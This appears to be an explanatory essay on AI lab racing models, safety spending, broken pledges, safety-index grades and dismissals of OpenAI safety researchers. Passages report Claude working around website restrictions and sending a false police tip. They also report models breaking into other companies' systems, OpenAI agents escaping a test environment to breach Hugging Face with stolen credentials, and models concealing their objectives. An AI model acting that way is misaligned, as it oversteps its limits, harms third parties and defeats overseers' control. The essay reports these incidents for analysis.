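Labs compete for a prize, and each counts only part of the danger it creates. These two problems make each other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. The share of the extra risk due to each problem depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between labs racing and labs following a common rule.

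If every lab gave safety 25% of its compute instead of 5%, the risk under racing would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would respond by racing harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers. Under a common rule, the same 25% would bring the risk down to 4.1%.

### Assumed inputs

Gan assumed the model's main inputs rather than estimating them from data. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The figures for racing are therefore built into the model, and only the comparisons with other situations are results.

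The results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's judgement of what strict regulation could achieve. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. In the baseline, a month of safety research is equally useful at every stage. If researchers instead learn most about safety by studying more capable models, an early delay would help less.

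If full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule still lowers risk to 3.8%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference on average. If full-speed risk is below about 12%, the hazard externality and the wish for earlier profits would push research above 50% even without a contest.

The 69-month takeoff period is not a recommendation for society. It nearly halts capability research, and the calculation leaves out both what customers would lose by waiting and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe.

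### More labs, open research and restraint by one lab

With two labs instead of three, research takes 11% of compute and the risk is 53%. With four or five labs, research takes 95% and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises in all of Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

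If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, because its findings would speed up everyone. In practice, a lab that published late or kept some research private would keep a head start. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

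A lab acting alone would achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as under a common rule.

In Gan's model, the White House Accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety. If the audits made safety research more productive, racing labs would speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the benefit. The model doesn't address how well auditors would do their work.

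### When competitors can restrain one another

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot punish a competitor that breaks a promise to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

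Whether the firms can restrain each other depends on how dangerous racing is. Three other quantities set the limits:

- α, how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability
- β, how fast its profit shrinks as its competitor's capability grows
- g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed

If the constant hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a truce in which both keep capability equal to safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, either the truce or racing can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

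In the middle range, both firms prefer the truce, but each will keep it only if it expects the other to. The threat of a full race can sustain the truce without government involvement. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that breaks the truce can then build a lead before its competitor notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the truce holds only if this delay is short enough. Labs now keep their strongest models unreleased, so they face this problem in practice.

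Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowing a competitor's strength raises the risk. But teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same knowledge to detect cheating and respond. Sharing information is therefore more likely to help if labs can still change course after they receive it.

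In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide resources between speed and safety, and if one firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). This is a more hopeful result than Gan's, in which competitors' response to a small slowdown by one lab depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so competitors would barely change their speed.

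Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. Staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a competitor, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some lab leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety.

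### Customers or research

If a regulator required a lab to spend more compute on safety, the lab would have to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's companion paper compares how much each choice reduces danger for the same loss of service to customers.

Taking compute from research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the takeoff period ends. In the baseline, the break-even point is where customers would get 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. If they could use nearly all the freed compute, their share would be 95%, and they should give up compute for safety first. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and research should contribute too.

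The baseline assumes that research takes half of all compute. If it took more than about 64%, research would be the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it freed. According to Gan, Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research should contribute. The comparison is rough because the 73% also includes safety research and the company's own use of its models.

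In the baseline, regulation could reduce risk substantially without slowing capability research. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, and the lab spent most of the extra safety compute early, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. A starting risk of 25% would fall to 14%. But the calculation covers one regulated lab and leaves out the possibility that competing labs would respond by racing harder.

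### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

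The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, or the two players split it if they were tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

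The analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People did not play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern was that participants copied each other's risk taking. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

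The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

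The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a competitor, so it cannot show that competition caused the risk taking. Players who took risks endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test the hazard externality. It gives some support to the idea that one lab's haste can lead another to rush, though online volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from people running labs.

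In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a similar game in groups of up to five. They found no consistent effect of group size, and some models that recalled the rules well still lost track of the game or miscalculated their payoffs. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether more labs would mean more danger.

### Objections to the race argument

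Some safety work also makes a product more useful, so it can win customers. This weakens the premise that caution slows a lab down, but mainly when the work prevents failures that customers notice. A customer choosing between two chatbots cannot easily tell which lab is less likely to lose control of a future model, and has little reason to pay more for that lab's product.

Liability and reputation can also make a lab bear more of the harm it causes, which matters because the threat of shared ruin may not be enough to stop labs from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it affects all players alike and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. A fine or lawsuit doesn't cancel out, because it falls on the responsible lab alone.

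Gan's table suggests that liability could cut the risk from 75% to 33% if it made each lab count all the danger that its own research adds. That figure includes only losses to the labs, so liability to the public could in principle deter them more. But a court cannot collect more than a lab owns, and courts might not survive the worst catastrophes. Liability is therefore better suited to a hospital shutdown than to a permanent loss of control over AI.

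Others doubt that even purely self-interested labs or countries would race so recklessly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the rewards of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *AI races*, an unpublished paper by Ord, argues that labs are unlikely to settle on very low safety because all of them would prefer other arrangements, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish safety research. But a lab that lost the draw would have a strong reason to continue in secret, so someone would have to enforce the deal.

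Founders may also care about more than winning. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted the harm to society as well as their own lost profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a founder who would be as happy for a competitor to succeed safely as to do so themselves has zero enmity and no reason to cut safety.

But concern for humanity can also increase enmity, as it did for OpenAI's founders, who feared that DeepMind would win. A founder who believes a competitor's victory would be disastrous for the world has as strong a reason to race as one who only wants money, and may have fewer qualms about it.

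## What labs spend on safety and which promises they keep

Gan's race model assumes that a lab going at full speed devotes 5% of its compute to safety research. Labs publish so little about their spending that this assumption is hard to check.

A lab's safety priority is how much speed, revenue or other research it will give up to make its models less likely to cause serious harm. Nobody can observe this directly, but outsiders can look at the share of compute, staff and papers that a lab devotes to safety, how long it tests a model, and what it does when caution costs money. Most of these measures can overstate the priority, because safety work often improves the product and a lab that cared only about profit would still do a lot of it.

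### Compute

The best figure for how much compute labs devote to safety covers one week at Anthropic. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), and research led by AI took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gave this snapshot and proposed that labs report how they allocate compute.

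Gan notes that the 6% is based on best-effort labels. A single week may also be unusual, since a lab probably uses more compute for safety when testing a new model than in the middle of a training run. No other frontier lab is known to have published an equivalent figure.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and doesn't plan it by individual workload, so its financial accounts have no line for safety. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in that half-year, included capability research, safety research, and use of Claude by staff and free users. The accounts don't show whether safety got a tenth of that money or almost none.

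The two figures allow a rough estimate. If research takes about three quarters of Anthropic's compute, 6% of that is about 4.5% of the total, close to Gan's assumption. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At 4.5%, safety would have received around $450 million in three months, more than Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

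A small share can therefore be a lot of money, but still far below what some researchers want. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than Anthropic's.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor could check such numbers. A lab would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and the auditor would then verify them. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if its purpose was safety. This rule would make it harder for a lab to relabel ordinary research as safety work, but it would also leave some real safety work out of the safety total.

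Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but probably not a safety share of only about 6%.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. It also expects those figures to change if labs agree to slow down together, which suggests that competition now affects how it divides its compute.

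### Staff, papers and testing time

No frontier lab is known to publish regular counts of its safety staff using a definition shared with other labs. The clearest external finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Even an accurate headcount would be hard to interpret. A "safety researcher" may spend most of the week making a chatbot more helpful, while a security engineer who protects model weights may not count as safety staff. Headcounts also leave out the growing part of the work that AI does. Anthropic's prospectus describes its models as increasingly performing its research, "including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A small team with plenty of compute may now get more done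 than a large team without it.

Published papers probably make labs look more committed to safety than they are. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of five companies' papers on generative AI concerned safety and reliability. But labs keep most of their work on frontier capabilities secret, and they have less reason to hide safety research. If a lab stopped publishing everything except safety research, the safety share of its papers would rise to 100% without any new safety work.

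The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true, and a week of automated tests could cover more than a month of manual ones. But some dangerous abilities take people a long time to find, and one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some were found only after two months.

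A lab can test a model thoroughly before release and still let its own staff rely on it before testing is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Longer testing may also become less informative. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

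### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. It has not published how much compute that work received before or after the change.

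The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

If OpenAI had kept exactly 20% of its July 2023 compute reserved for the team while its total compute tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. The promise would have covered more compute if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and the team could have received less in the early years if OpenAI was allowed to save most of the compute for the end. The announcement didn't settle either question, so even an outsider with full access to OpenAI's records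 might have been unable to tell whether it had kept the promise.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Safety frameworks contain more detailed promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached predefined danger limits. The table shows what changed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

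| Lab | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not to release a model while its remaining risk was high | Since April 2025, it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | To put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready | The promise to pause no longer has any real force, in the Future of Life Institute's reading |
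| Anthropic | To pause training, alone if necessary, if its safeguards fell behind | Since February 2026, it will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before relaxing a requirement, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are useful, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

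The frameworks also improved in some ways. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Anthropic's provides for outside review of its risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy to Time, arguing that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The race models support part of this argument. But if every lab's rules depend on its competitors' behaviour, one careless lab can give all the others an excuse to weaken theirs. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

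The labs' public support for a pause has the same weakness. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause.

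Despite its weaker written promise, Anthropic chose caution on its own in November, when it held back new advanced models and postponed its next training run. But competitors, customers and governments can plan around a promise more easily than around a decision the company can reverse at any time.

Labs have also kept some kinds of promise much better than others. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, reports how well 16 companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, with an average score of 53%. Companies averaged 71% on sharing safety research, which can bring them credit, and 17% on protecting their model weights, where 11 scored zero. Such scores depend on public evidence, so part of the gap may come from companies that protect their weights but don't discuss how.

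### When caution costs money

How a lab acts when safety and profit clearly conflict is better evidence of its commitment to safety than how much it spends. Anthropic, for example, lost a contract after refusing the Pentagon's terms. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could also cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

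A lab that takes a costly stand on one question may still not be careful about others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in one such strike, and that the use did not violate the company's limits because a person had made the final decision.

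Anthropic made another difficult choice on 9 October 2026, when it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

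In the best-known case, from July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That decision had a drawback, because a lab that sells AI agents needs to know how they behave on the open internet, and a simulated website is a poorer test. Safety research suffers too, since some misbehaviour may appear only on real sites. The disclosure was also commercially awkward, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and published its prospectus 17 days later. But hiding the incidents from future shareholders could have led to lawsuits, so disclosing them may have been both cautious and in Anthropic's own interest.

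Critics objected mainly to the delay. The Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic had already disclosed a similar delay at the end of July, when it revealed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during internal tests and that this had gone unnoticed for months, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

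These delays suggest that Anthropic's monitoring had not kept up with what its models could do. Its response after discovering the problem was stricter than its precautions beforehand. The incidents also make Anthropic look worse than a lab that had the same problems and never found or disclosed them, which makes it hard to rank labs by their public record.

A more basic problem is that spending and precautions show effort rather than results. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes this complaint about the company's public-benefit disclosures. The first of five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) does concern results: "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". But there is no agreed way to measure progress towards that goal, so outsiders mostly have to judge the effort.

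### How outside experts grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control.

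The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

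| Company | Who holds most control | Score | Grade | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its co-founders and a trust | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders have most of the votes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Its managers and investors, under Chinese state direction | 0.88 | D- | D |
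| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, under Chinese state direction | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, under Chinese state direction | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral (France) | Its founders and investors | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in it, a D+.

The index partly measures how open a company is. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the institute evidence and is itself an indicator in the index. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

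The institute also has its own views about what labs should do. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor grades of late 2025 on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the institute. Several of the reviewers are also well known for their warnings about AI.

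Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was also an early investor in Anthropic, the top-ranked lab. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they gave Anthropic only a C+. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one or two reviewers account for Anthropic's lead.

Other ratings offer limited independent confirmation. The nonprofit SaferAI publishes its own assessment of safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part of its index. If both favour the same lab, they may be relying on the same judgement.

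### Does the kind of control predict the score?

The two labs with a nonprofit or a trust over their boards came first and second. They averaged 2.47, compared with 1.11 for the four companies where one or two founders have most of the votes. If the nine scores were shuffled, those two labs would take the top two places about once in 36 tries.

That calculation makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because anyone who has seen the results can find some feature that the top two labs share. The governance grade also rewards companies whose legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so the index partly measures that structure, which is supposed to predict the score. But averaging the other five grades gives the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie.

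A bigger problem is that the labs differ in many other ways. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were already worried about AI and chose unusual legal structures for that reason. The same worry could explain their labs' safety work. Money could matter too, since the three highest-scoring labs can all afford large testing teams. Nationality affects the results because Chinese companies publish fewer of the documents the reviewers looked for.

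Founder control by itself predicts very little about a lab's safety score. Google DeepMind, whose parent company two founders can control, scored only slightly below OpenAI and about three times as high as xAI. Between the two latest editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell. Zuckerberg and Musk kept their voting majorities throughout, so a change in who held the votes can't explain either move.

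## Employees as a check on owners

Founders with a majority of votes can overrule every other shareholder, but they can't build a model without researchers. Employees who think their lab is careless can object from within or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality, and who would have been the most persistent critics, are often the first to leave. He also pointed out that leaving doesn't protect anyone from a harm that reaches everybody. A researcher who resigns because a lab's models are dangerous is still exposed to that danger.

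### Why labs need their researchers

Few people have trained a frontier model, and much of what they know about why training runs fail has not been written down. Competitors will hire them immediately. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join.

Some employees have more of this power than others. A lab can release its next model without most of its safety researchers, but not without the people who train it, so the staff most likely to object may be the ones it needs least. AI is also taking over more of the research, which could make all of them easier to replace.

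Share grants weaken researchers' power. Labs pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and anyone who resigns early gives up the rest. Those who stay get richer if the lab grows quickly, so they have a reason to dislike delay. The effect can reverse once employees have sold enough stock to live on, because they can then afford to quit.

Confidentiality terms limit what people can say even after they leave. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself, and its documents let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign, though he expected to lose stock worth about $1.7 million. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and said it had never cancelled anyone's earned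 shares.

Labs still have ordinary confidentiality rules because they need to protect their model weights and training methods from theft. But rules broad enough to do that can also stop an employee from describing a safety problem.

### Resignations and the labs that followed

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how it balanced safety against commercial growth, and founded Anthropic in 2021. A larger group left in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that August that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Kokotajlo told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI had met a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

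People who left OpenAI over the years took their concerns to very different places.

| Who left OpenAI | What they did next | What that added |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | Founded Anthropic | A competing lab |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR | An outside evaluator |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | A competing lab that planned to sell nothing before it reached superintelligence |
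| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic | Safety expertise at an existing competitor |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project | Public forecasts of AI's dangers |

Anthropic's founding has probably improved some safety practices at other labs. The company published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. Anthropic also gives worried researchers at those labs another place to work, which makes their threats to leave more believable.

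But Anthropic's founding added a competitor, which raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's race model. The model assumes that all labs are equally careful, so it overstates the added risk if Anthropic is more careful than the others. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, and it later said it had not wanted to set off a race. It now competes at the frontier and has weakened its promise to pause even if other labs do not. Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, so its overall effect on safety is uncertain.

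Even a researcher who moves to an existing lab may not make the industry safer. If the worst danger comes from the least careful lab, moving its critics to the most careful one could make matters worse. The case for leaving is clearest when people then check the labs from outside. Christiano's departure, for example, helped create an organization that evaluates the labs and does not compete with them.

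Labs founded over safety lose people too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "the world is in peril". Their reasons varied. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes an OpenAI researcher who resigned because advertising in ChatGPT could become a way to manipulate users. A public resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the person who noticed it can no longer take part in the lab's decisions about it.

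### Warnings and open letters

Thirteen people signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. They wanted labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not punish staff who went public after those channels failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories had blamed confidentiality agreements for their silence, so the lack of detail was partly what they were complaining about, but it still left readers unable to judge the danger.

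Private warnings can also fail simply because managers ignore them. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a congressional letter that cites The New York Times (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If that account is right, the employees reported the problem to the right people but had no power to delay the tests.

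On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of employees from the leading labs asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had a way to slow everyone at once. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. About a third of the signatories, 394, worked at OpenAI.

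Yet *Pacing the Frontier* hardly challenged the labs' owners. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories asked the government to make slowing down possible later, but did not ask any lab to slow down now, so the request required nothing of their employers at the time. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a newer lab, went further. In a comment beside his signature, he urged labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down themselves, before the government got involved.

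Several lab heads publicly backed a slowdown in September. The letter may have made that easier by showing them how many of their staff agreed. But the Hugging Face breach became public the same month as the letter and could explain the change just as well. The White House Accord, signed two months after the letter, included no request for labs to slow down.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Jasmine Wang, who says she coined the term "pacing" in this sense, was among three members of OpenAI's safety staff whose dismissal became public on 1 October. The others, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

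OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

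Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, said the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

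Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said that senior leaders knew of this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

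Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, that were set to delete messages automatically. She also reports that the researchers denied giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Deleted messages make it harder for a company to check what its staff have shared. But many people who care about security use this setting routinely, and Redwood was helping OpenAI analyse the breach.

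Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI considered clear and they considered unsettled, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because they disliked what the three were doing. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers shared, with whom, or which policy they broke. It is also unclear whether the company would have dismissed someone on a product team for the same conduct.

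Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman a letter with similar questions on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have published any, and companies do not have to reply to letters from individual members of Congress.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened. Later in October, METR published a report describing gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its inside assessors. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is harder to check because there is no record of warnings that people decide not to give.

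OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. In early 2026, KFGO reports, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". These cases don't prove retaliation, since dissenters can also break rules. But each time the company held most of the evidence, and outsiders could not tell which side was right.

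### What the law protects

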